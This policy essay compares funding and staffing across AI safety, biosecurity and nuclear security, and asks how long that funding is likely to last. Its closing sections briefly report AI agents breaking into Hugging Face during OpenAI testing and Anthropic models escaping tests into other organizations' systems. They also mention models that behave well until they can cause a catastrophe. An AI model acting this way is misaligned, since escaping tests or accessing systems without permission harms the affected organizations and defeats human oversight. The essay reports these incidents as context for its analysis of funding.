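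That rule leaves out nearly all government scientists who prepare for pandemics. Dividing budgets by an assumed cost per person gives an estimate of their number. The strict total for biosecurity includes about $900 million for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. If each researcher costs $250,000 a year, including materials and overheads, this money supports about 3,600 people. Adding the 160 specialists brings the number of people to around 3,800.

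This wider count still leaves out staff at drug companies, DNA suppliers and other governments' agencies. The assumed cost per researcher matters just as much. At $500,000, the total would be about 2,000.

### Nuclear security

The same method gives a rough count for nuclear security. The assumed full cost per person is $200,000 for those who mainly do policy work or inspections and $400,000 for those who need laboratories or monitoring stations. For the last row of the table, half the money is also assumed to go to equipment, construction and transport.

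| Group | Budget | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks, academics and campaigners paid by donors | $30 million | 150 |
| State Department arms control bureau | $31 million | 155 |
| UN disarmament office | $10 million | 50 |
| Test-ban organization | $125 million | 310 |
| NNSA nonproliferation and arms control line | $212 million | 530 |
| **Arms control and war prevention** | **$0.4 billion** | **About 1,200** |
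| IAEA safety, security and verification | $220 million | 1,100 |
| Other US nonproliferation programs | $1.9 billion | 2,400 |
| **Total with nonproliferation** | **$2.6 billion** | **About 4,700** |

These estimates are much weaker evidence than a list of staff would be. If the true costs per person are twice as high as assumed, the totals fall to 600 and 2,350, and if they are half as high, the totals double. Academics are the hardest group to estimate, since a professor of international relations may spend one year on deterrence and the next on trade. The totals exclude diplomats at ordinary embassies.

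### Dollars per person

Spending per person, calculated by dividing each field's strict dollar total by its headcount, differs greatly between fields. The table uses $2.3 billion for AI safety, the midpoint of the $2.0 billion to $2.6 billion range, and counts "a few thousand" people as 3,000.

| Field | Dollars | People | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, narrow | $2.3 billion | 1,100 | $2.1 million |
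| AI safety, wide | $2.3 billion | 3,000 | $770,000 |
| Biosecurity, narrow | $2.3 billion | 160 | $14 million |
| Biosecurity, wide | $2.3 billion | 3,800 | $610,000 |
| Nuclear security, narrow | $0.4 billion | 1,200 | $340,000 |
| Nuclear security, wide | $2.6 billion | 4,700 | $550,000 |

The $14 million figure overstates spending per biosecurity specialist because most of the $2.3 billion pays for flu research, smallpox vaccine and other work that the narrow headcount doesn't cover. Dividing only the known $170 million from donors by the 160 specialists gives $1.1 million each. Even that is probably too high, because some grants last several years and some donated money pays for equipment.

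The $2.1 million per person for AI safety comes from dividing 2026 money by the number of people in 2025. Replacing the 2026 donations with the $510 million that donors gave in 2025 brings the total to about $1.1 billion, or $1.0 million per person. The company spending in that total also pays for many safety staff whom McAleese didn't count. The nuclear amounts follow from the costs assumed in the staff estimate, so they can't confirm anything about costs.

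Differences would remain even with perfect data, because money is spent on different things in each field. The table shows what another $10 million a year might buy. The stockpile figure assumes that 300 people run the US national stockpile on its $1 billion budget, at a cost of $200,000 each.

| Employer | Budget per person | What $10 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| AI company safety team | $1.5 million | 7 people |
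| Arms control office | $200,000 | 50 people |
| Vaccine stockpile | $3.3 million | 3 people and $9.4 million of products and storage |

An AI company has to outbid rivals that want the same researchers for other work. An arms control office pays government salaries and needs little beyond offices, travel and interpreters. The stockpile spends nearly all its money on medicines and equipment. Doubling its supply of an effective vaccine might protect many more people, but doubling its staff wouldn't. Counting people instead of dollars would therefore make the stockpile look tiny, rather than the arms control office.

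### Whether the order of the fields changes

Under the narrow definition, nuclear security looks most neglected by spending, but biosecurity looks most neglected by number of people. Nuclear security gets far less money than AI safety and biosecurity, which get about the same amount. Biosecurity has only 160 people, compared with 1,100 in AI safety and roughly 1,200 in nuclear security. One more full-time worker would increase biosecurity's specialist workforce by 0.6% and AI safety's by 0.09%.

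The inclusion rules exaggerate the gap between AI safety and biosecurity. McAleese included organizations that work on many kinds of AI risk, including ordinary misuse, while the biosecurity tally includes only full-time work against the worst cases. But AI safety would still be the larger field if at least 15% of the 1,100 people McAleese counted met the stricter test.

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, reached a similar view without a headcount. *Ajeya's quick takes* calls biosecurity "a lot more neglected right now" and suggests that a number of generalists should move there from AI safety. Cotra considers AI the more important problem overall, but thinks biosecurity has more straightforward work that nobody is doing yet.

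Nuclear security's rank depends on whether government staff count. Its 1,200 people include officials and laboratory staff whose work is relevant to nuclear war but may not focus on the largest wars. Excluding government and international bodies leaves only the 150 people paid by donors, about as many as in biosecurity. AI safety then has by far the most people, even after removing the roughly 135 government staff from McAleese's list.

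Under the wide definition, AI safety has the fewest people, with about 3,000, compared with 3,800 in biosecurity and 4,700 in nuclear security. Spending is also similar across the three fields, so this ranking could easily change. If biosecurity and nuclear staff cost twice as much as assumed, both fields would have fewer people than AI safety. But both probably have more scientists and inspectors working for other governments, and counting them would leave AI safety further behind.

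80,000 Hours compares the few thousand people working on AI safety with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. This fairly shows that AI safety is small relative to environmental protection or public health as a whole. It doesn't show that AI safety has fewer people than biosecurity, because much of the World Health Organization's work has little to do with catastrophic pandemics.

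## Spending measured against the size of the risk

Under the strict counting rule, AI safety now gets about as much money as biosecurity. People who still call it neglected often argue that the total is tiny compared with the danger, or with what companies spend on building AI. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) put the world's spending on alignment at under $400 million a year. That was 0.3% of the $131.5 billion that venture capitalists invested in AI start-ups in 2024.

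This reply mixes up three measures. The first is the total amount of money a field receives. The second is that total divided by the expected harm (the chance of a catastrophe times the damage it would do). The third is the total divided by the spending that creates the risk. Only the first belongs in the neglectedness factor of 80,000 Hours' formula.

### Why dividing by harm counts scale twice

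The formula already has a factor for scale, so an analyst who also adjusts neglectedness for harm counts the harm twice. Suppose two problems are equally solvable, but problem A has an expected harm of 4 units and gets $8 billion a year, while problem B has an expected harm of 1 unit and gets $1 billion.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 4 | 1 |
| Neglectedness (1 ÷ spending) | 1/8 | 1 |
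| **Scale × neglectedness** | **0.5** | **1** |
| Neglectedness adjusted for harm (harm ÷ spending) | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Scale × adjusted neglectedness** | **2** | **1** |

Extra money does twice as much good on problem B, but the adjusted version ranks problem A higher because it squares the scale. On 80,000 Hours' point system, a tenfold difference in harm would add four points instead of two, which could give the more harmful problem a clear lead when the scores would otherwise be close.

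Michael Wiebe has proposed dropping the word "neglected" because its everyday meaning already includes importance. Wiebe would call the dollars spent "crowdedness" and discuss importance separately. In Wiebe's terms, someone who says that $2.3 billion is tiny given the stakes is making a claim about AI's importance, and AI safety could still be as crowded as biosecurity.

Harm per dollar, used on its own, correctly ranks two problems if returns are logarithmic and the problems are equally solvable, as in the fourth row of the table. Multiplying it by scale is a mistake because harm already includes scale.

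### A simple race model

Comparing safety spending with development spending is better justified. If researchers must solve a safety problem before AI reaches some dangerous capability, faster development leaves them less time.

Suppose developers reach the capability after spending C dollars in total, and they spend c a year. They get there in C ÷ c years. If safety researchers spend s a year, they will have spent s × C ÷ c by then. If the problem takes W dollars to solve, they finish in time only if:

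s ÷ c ≥ W ÷ C

The left side is the ratio of safety spending to development spending. In an illustrative case, C is $400 billion, c is $80 billion a year, s is $3 billion a year and W is $20 billion. The capability then arrives in five years, when safety researchers have spent only $15 billion of the $20 billion they need. They would finish in time if safety spending rose to $4 billion a year or development spending fell to $60 billion a year. If development spending doubled, safety spending would have to rise to $8 billion a year.

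In practice, nobody knows W, the amount of safety work needed. The chance of success might instead rise by the same amount with each doubling of the total safety work done before the deadline. If that total is $15 billion, a one-time gift of $100 million raises it by 0.7%. If development goes twice as fast, the total is only $7.5 billion and the same gift raises it by 1.3%. Under this assumption, faster development makes success less likely but the next dollar more valuable, provided researchers can spend it in time. If W is fixed and far out of reach, the next dollar doesn't improve the chance of success.

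The ratio matters less if extra development money doesn't speed up progress much. Gan (2026) assumes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that halving the compute for capability research slows it to about 71% of its former pace, not 50%. On that assumption, doubling development spending in the example would shorten the five years to three and a half.

Progress can also speed up without more money, which the ratio does not measure. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR believes AI itself explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. During METR's assessment, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, which is the race model's argument.

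Slowing AI development doesn't always reduce risk, however. Gan separates the danger of training each stronger model from the ongoing danger of using a model of a given strength. Slower development prolongs the second danger, so the total risk rises if safety research produces nothing useful in the extra time. The extra time also helps little if researchers can only learn what they need from models that don't exist yet.

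The timing of safety work matters too. In Gan's main scenario, a lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. Raising safety to a steady 14.8% by taking compute from customers lowers the chance to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early, while taking the same total from customers, lowers it to 51%. These numbers follow from assumed risks, so they illustrate the effect of timing but don't predict it.

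### What AI development costs in 2026

The largest available figure for AI development is capital spending on data centers, chips and other infrastructure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives the 2026 plans of five companies:

| Company | Capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
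| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Up to $88 billion |
| **Total** | **Up to $828 billion** |

The first four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Their total for the year will be nearly three times what it was two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

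The $2.3 billion for AI safety is 0.3% of the $828 billion for infrastructure. But much of that infrastructure will run existing models for customers, which doesn't bring dangerous capabilities much closer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including what it used to serve customers.

Anthropic's accounts give a better idea of what a frontier lab spends on development. Gan takes several figures from the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. At most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year was for paying customers. At these rates, Anthropic spends about $16 billion a year on compute for research, model development, internal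 use and free users. If five leading labs each spent that much, the total would be about $80 billion a year.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. That sum presumably covers many years, so comparing it with one year of safety spending would make safety spending look far smaller, relative to compute, than it is.

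Anthropic has also disclosed the share of its research compute that went to safety. According to Gan, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates the share at about 6%, based on best-effort labels from a single week. Six percent of $16 billion is about $1 billion a year, almost twice the middle estimate of $533 million for the safety staff of all the companies. The true amount is probably somewhat lower, because the $16 billion includes compute for free users and some internal use that isn't research.

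Adding $1 billion raises the AI safety total from $2.0–2.6 billion to $3.0–3.6 billion. Biosecurity gets $2.4–3.4 billion under the strict rule with company spending included, so AI safety may now be slightly ahead. If the other four labs also gave 6%, AI safety would get about $7 billion, more than twice as much as biosecurity. That estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the five.

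### The call for a third of research budgets

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on major tech companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Available measures of safety's share are much lower:

| Measure | Safety's share |
|---|---|
| Staff at four AI companies, by Olson's count | 3.4% |
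| Anthropic's research compute in one week | About 6% |
| Papers at the main machine-learning conferences, 2026 | 8.3% |
| Share that Bengio and colleagues want | At least 33% |

None of these comparisons is quite right. Olson's figure is a share of all employees, including sales staff, so safety's share of research staff must be higher. The call for a third also covers work beyond preventing catastrophes, such as reducing bias and defending against AI-run influence campaigns. Counting that work would narrow the gap, but Anthropic would still have to spend more than five times its reported share to reach a third. For five labs spending $80 billion a year between them, a third would be about $27 billion.

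Bengio and colleagues argue that many safety problems won't disappear as models get larger, so they need dedicated research. That is a good reason for labs to spend more, but it doesn't show that a third is the right amount. In the race model, the necessary ratio depends on how hard the safety problem is compared with reaching the dangerous capability. 5% could be enough for an easy problem, while even half might be too little for a very hard one.

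A lab could also reach a third by relabeling ordinary research as safety. To prevent this, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes counting any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. Outside auditors would check labs' reports, which are not yet required. Gan points out that the voluntary pact AI companies agreed with the White House in September sets no minimum for safety compute.

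### The same ratio for pandemics and nuclear war

If AI safety counts as neglected because it gets a small fraction of what companies spend on AI, the same test should apply to nuclear security and biosecurity. The table uses $3.3 billion for AI safety, which includes Anthropic's safety compute, and $2.9 billion for biosecurity, the midpoint of its range. The $300 billion for biotechnology research is an assumption.

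| Spending on safety | Spending that may create the risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, $3.3 billion | Capital spending, $828 billion | 0.4% |
| AI safety, $3.3 billion | Five labs' development compute, $80 billion | 4% |
| Arms control and war prevention, $0.4 billion | Nuclear weapons, $118.8 billion | 0.3% |
| The same plus nonproliferation, $2.6 billion | Nuclear weapons, $118.8 billion | 2% |
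| Biosecurity, $2.9 billion | All biotechnology research, $300 billion | 1% |
| Biosecurity, $2.9 billion | Synthetic DNA sales, $2.9 billion | 100% |

AI does not stand out in this comparison, since its ratio is about the same as the one for preventing nuclear war by the broad measure and higher than either nuclear ratio by the narrow measure. The ratio for biosecurity depends almost entirely on which research counts as dangerous, because most biotechnology has nothing to do with pandemics and much of it helps to stop them.

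The race model also fits AI better than the other fields. Nuclear weapons already exist, so arms control doesn't have to be ready before they arrive. More weapons spending may change the yearly risk, but it doesn't reduce the time left to prepare. Biosecurity is partly a race, because better tools may soon let more people design a pathogen and defenses should be ready first, but natural pandemics would happen even if biotechnology stopped advancing. A low ratio is therefore more worrying for AI than for nuclear war, but only to the extent that safety researchers face a deadline.

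An analyst should also avoid counting that deadline twice. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe normally assume some speed of development. If an estimate already assumes that labs will move fast and spend little on safety, the ratio is part of the scale estimate and shouldn't raise AI's score again.

### How far the ranking depends on risk estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. The table divides each chance by current spending on that risk, using $0.4 billion for nuclear war. It then repeats the calculation with a lower estimate for AI, and with expected deaths instead of the chance of existential catastrophe.

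| Harm per $1 billion of yearly spending | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimates | **3.0 points** | 1.1 points | 0.25 points |
| The same, with AI at 1 in 100 | 0.3 points | **1.1 points** | 0.25 points |
| Expected deaths over a century | 240 million | 90 million | **450 million** |

Each field ranks first in one row. The last row uses Ord's probabilities for AI and pandemic catastrophes and assumes that either would kill 8 billion people. For nuclear war, it assumes an 18% chance within a century and a billion deaths. That toll is very high for an average nuclear war. At 200 million deaths, the nuclear figure would fall to 90 million expected deaths per $1 billion of spending, level with pandemics.

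Spending in these rows differs between fields by a factor of about eight, while Ord's risk estimates differ by a factor of 100. A ranking of the fields by harm per dollar therefore depends mostly on the risk estimates, and counting budgets more carefully would rarely change it.

People also disagree about the size of a single risk. Gan tested the plan that does more safety work early against four starting estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The plan lowered a 75% chance by 24 percentage points, a 25% chance by 11, a 10% chance by 5 and a 5% chance by 2.4. Someone who starts at 75% would therefore expect the same safety work to reduce the risk by ten times as many percentage points as someone who starts at 5% would, though both would agree on how crowded the field is.

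## Whether the money will last

A field's funding can rise or fall sharply within a few years, so its total for 2026 is a poor guide to how crowded the field will be later. This matters to donors because future funding may pay for the same work as a gift made today.

The table starts from the strict totals for 2026, including Anthropic's safety compute. It shows what each field would get over five years if biosecurity spending stays flat and AI safety spending takes one of three paths.

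| | 2026 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, flat | $2.9 billion | $14.5 billion |
| AI safety, growing 50% a year | $3.3 billion | $43.5 billion |
| AI safety, flat | $3.3 billion | $16.5 billion |
| AI safety, halving every year | $3.3 billion | $6.4 billion |

Suppose the benefit grows with the logarithm of a field's total funding over five years, and the fields are otherwise alike. Another dollar for AI safety would then do a third as much good as another dollar for biosecurity if AI safety funding keeps growing, but more than twice as much if it keeps halving.

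This calculation assumes that a dollar is equally useful in any year. But if the field's budget is about to grow a lot, a dollar spent on training now may be more useful, because the field will need trained people to use the new money.

### Panic and neglect

In 2015 Jim Kim, then president of the World Bank, described the world's response to pandemics as "panic, neglect, panic, neglect". *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), by the bank-established International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, took its title from the phrase. According to the report, governments spend heavily on a serious outbreak and stop paying for preparedness when news coverage fades. The group didn't think cost was the main obstacle, because better preparedness might cost less than $1 per person a year in a country with a working health system. But politicians find it hard to defend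 spending when "the mark of success is that nothing happens".

The West African Ebola epidemic killed more than 11,000 people before it ended in 2016. A year later, Yamey, Schäferhoff and Aars (2017) judged in *Financing of international collective action for epidemic and pandemic preparedness* that the world was already neglecting preparedness again. After COVID-19, a panel appointed by the G20 asked for an extra $15 billion a year in international funding. The World Bank's Pandemic Fund, which opened in 2022, raised only about $2 billion in its first years.

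American biodefense spending rose just as sharply after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, but most of the increase lasted. Spending went from $1.3 billion in 2001 to $5.0 billion in 2002 and $9.5 billion in 2005, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007). About $2.5 billion of the 2005 figure was for Project BioShield, to be spent over several years. The SARS outbreak of 2003 came during this rise, so its effect on budgets is hard to isolate.

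| US spending | Earlier high | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons defense, without BioShield | $7.0 billion (2005) | $6.2 billion (2007) | −12% |
| State and local preparedness grants | $940 million (2002) | $651 million (2016) | −31% |
| Hospital preparedness grants | $515 million (2004) | $255 million (2016) | −50% |
| Global health security | $1.67 billion (2021) | $1.49 billion (2023) | −11% |

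The figures for the two grant programs come from Homeland Security Today's *States’ Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts*, and those for global health security come from KFF's *The U.S. Government and Global Health Security*. The table leaves out emergency money, such as the $5.4 billion that Congress provided for Ebola in December 2014, which was almost as much as a normal year of civilian biodefense funding.

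*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* puts the biodefense budget 13 years after the attacks at nearly 11 times its 2001 level. Sell and Watson's $6.7 billion for 2014 is only five times the center's figure for 2001, so the multiple depends on which programs are included. By either measure, the budget never fell back near its 2001 level.

Grants to states and hospitals did worse. State grants came to $654 million in 2024, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026). Prices had risen by about three quarters since 2002, and the grants bought around 60% less than in 2002. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) found that the CDC's funding for prevention and preparedness fell between 2011 and 2020, while the NIH's prevention funding rose from 2008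 to 2019. The local staff who would respond to an outbreak are therefore more neglected than American biodefense as a whole.

Data on international funding are also partial evidence against the cycle. *Follow the money* found that spending on most kinds of preparedness was fairly stable from 2016, apart from the jump in vaccination money in 2022. But the data start after the worst of the Ebola epidemic, so they could miss an earlier fall.

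### The plan of 2021 and the cuts that followed

In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, starting with $15 billion, as Buntz (2021) reported. The White House compared the effort to the Apollo moon missions, according to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*.

Congress never provided most of the money. The first House version of a large spending bill included $51.8 billion for public health and preparedness, according to KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021). Lawmakers then halved the whole package, and the Senate did not pass it. The administration next requested $88.2 billion over five years, according to the White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022). By the 2024 budget,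 it was asking for $20 billion over five years, according to Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?* (2024).

Spread over ten years, the 2021 plan would have added $6.5 billion a year, about three times what the United States now spends under the strict rule. Anyone who counted on that money would have expected biosecurity to soon become much less neglected.

In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) moved to take back $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants, most of it for disease surveillance and laboratories (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, *Ready or Not*, 2026). Courts blocked the cuts in the states that sued, but the cases were still open at the end of the year. HHS also eliminated thousands of jobs. President Trump proposed cutting the CDC's budget by about half for 2026, but Congress refused and kept it roughly level at $9.2 billion.

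In August 2025 HHS began winding down 22 BARDA mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It canceled work on a bird flu vaccine, ended a contract with Emory University and turned down proposals from Pfizer and Sanofi, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025). In May it had revoked an almost $600 million contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

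mRNA vaccines greatly reduced severe illness and death from COVID-19, although HHS said they are ineffective against respiratory infections. Manufacturers can also redesign them quickly for a new virus, so they are among the more promising defenses against an unfamiliar pathogen. BARDA's budget for advanced development rose slightly in 2026, so the budget total does not reflect the loss.

Relabeling existing money could also make biodefense spending look higher without adding any. In 2026, for example, lawmakers criticized an agreement to move NIH research money to the military's biodefense programs, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense*.

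### What kept some programs going

In the 2004 budget, Congress provided $5.6 billion to fund Project BioShield for ten years. It released the money in three parts, the last for use through 2013. Drug makers could therefore expect a buyer even if politicians lost interest. When the fund ran out, the program had to compete for money every year.

BARDA is a standing agency with its own staff and budget. Congress made it possible with a preparedness law in 2006, according to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that BARDA had signed purchase contracts worth more than $2 billion and that 80 more products were in development. BARDA's contractors have good reason to lobby for the agency, since a company that makes smallpox vaccine, for example, has few other customers.

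A treaty obligation seems to help less without funding. The International Health Regulations require countries to be able to detect and respond to outbreaks, but only a third of countries reported in 2014 that they could.

AI safety has weaker versions of most of these supports:

| Support | Biodefense | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year money | BioShield's ten-year fund | Some large grants; a flat UK budget plan to 2030 |
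| Standing agencies | BARDA and the CDC | The UK institute; a US center without a permanent leader |
| Treaty duties | Health regulations that many countries don't meet | No treaty that requires safety spending |
| Companies with an interest | Vaccine and drug makers | AI companies and firms that test models |

AI companies may be AI safety's strongest supporters, since they have far more money and political influence than vaccine makers. But while vaccine makers want the government to buy more vaccine, AI companies may want it to pay for safety tests without acting on bad results.

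### A steady budget and a spike

Suppose a field gets $1 billion over ten years. It could get $100 million every year, or $460 million in the first year and $60 million in each of the other nine. Assume each worker costs $500,000 a year and is half as productive as an experienced one for their first two years in the field.

| | Steady budget | Spike |
|---|---|---|
| Staff for all ten years | 200 | 120 |
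| Extra staff for the first year only | 0 | 800 |
| Useful person-years after three years | 400 | 640 |
| Useful person-years after six years | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Useful person-years after ten years | 1,800 | 1,480 |

Over ten years the spike buys 18% less work, because 800 people leave while they are still learning the job. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2025), which asks Congress for more money, similarly argues that temporary emergency funding can't sustain health departments' trained workforce, or the local relationships and trust that staff build over years.

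The surge in spending after the anthrax letters let many of about 2,000 public health laboratories quickly upgrade equipment, build computer networks and hire staff, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*. But states fell short of the goals for their 2002 grants, *HHS Bioterrorism Preparedness Programs* reports.

A spike in funding works better for buying goods that last. The extra $400 million could buy 20 million reusable masks at $20 each. AI safety has less to stockpile because computer chips go out of date within a few years. The recipients could also save the $400 million and spread it over ten years to employ another 80 people.

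A deadline can reverse the result. If dangerous AI arrives in three years, the spike will have paid for 60% more useful work by then. But the field would have to find 920 capable people at once, which would be very hard for AI safety, with its current workforce of between 1,100 and a few thousand.

### Dependence on a few donors

AI safety has already lost one major donor suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022. Its staff hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year for AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes, and had committed about $160 million by September. FTX went bankrupt in November, the staff resigned, and many grantees never received the rest of their grants.

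The collapse also hurt nuclear security. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, June 2022) estimated that MacArthur's exit would leave a gap of about $5 million a year, even after counting new donors such as Longview. Longview's nuclear program had hoped for about $10 million a year from the Future Fund but ended up with around $500,000 to give away in 2023.

AI safety funding recovered because other donors, especially Coefficient, kept giving. But it now depends heavily on Coefficient, which provides between 54% and about 75% of donors' money in 2026. If Coefficient halved its grants, the donors' total would fall by 27% to 37%.

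New donors could reduce this dependence. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, though some of that would be investments rather than gifts. *We're building grantmaking.ai* predicts billions from new donors, growing foundations and AI company employees whose shares have become valuable. The first post recruits grantmakers and the second promotes a funding platform, and emphasizing how much money is coming serves both purposes.

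Donations of $20 billion over five years would average $4 billion a year, more than twice the highest estimate for 2026. But much of the money depends on the value of AI companies. Meta's shares lost about two thirds of their value in 2022. If AI shares did the same and donations shrank in proportion, the $4 billion would become $1.3 billion, slightly less than donors give now. A crash could also make companies cut their safety teams, so both sources of funding could shrink together. But a crash would probably slow AI development too, giving researchers more time.

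A crash would threaten the OpenAI Foundation's giving less. If its $167 billion stake lost two-thirds of its value, it would still be worth about $56 billion, more than 200 times what Manifund estimates the foundation will give for AI resilience in 2026. How much it gives to AI safety will depend more on what it chooses to fund than on OpenAI's share price.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Similarly alarming events have led to surges in biodefense spending, and Congress reacted quickly to this one.

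By July 23, House members had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, another House bill proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). At a Senate hearing that month, Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

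In November, House members started a caucus on AI safety. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, although the White House opposes regulating AI (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus plans to promote safety bills, brief members after incidents and raise public awareness, but its announcement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026), includes no funding goal.

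These proposals are about rules and liability rather than research budgets. After the anthrax letters, by contrast, President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism spending bill within about four months. The difference may be partly because the anthrax killed people and the break-in didn't. Rules could still force companies to pay for tests and security, and OpenAI has already expanded its costly monitoring without waiting for a law.

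The break-in also probably does not explain all the political activity. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that one set of Senate talks began largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned.

### Why AI safety money might keep growing

Companies that sell AI agents need customers to trust them, so some safety spending should grow with sales. If a company devotes a fixed share of its research compute to safety, its safety spending also rises as it buys more chips.

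Fears about AI security could also last longer than fear of a pandemic usually does. Influenza pandemics come roughly every three or four decades, which gives governments time to neglect the risk. AI incidents are already more frequent. Anthropic has disclosed three cases in which its models escaped tests and got into other organizations' systems. People could get used to such incidents, but new and more capable models will keep giving governments reasons to worry.

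This is a good case for expecting more money for reliability and cybersecurity. The case is weaker for research on models that behave well until they have a chance to cause a catastrophe, because customers may never notice the problem and there may be no incident that reveals it in time. Biodefense kept most of its money after 2001, but much of it went to defenses against anthrax, which had caused the alarm but can't cause a pandemic. AI safety budgets could likewise grow for years while work on the worst cases still depends on a few donors.
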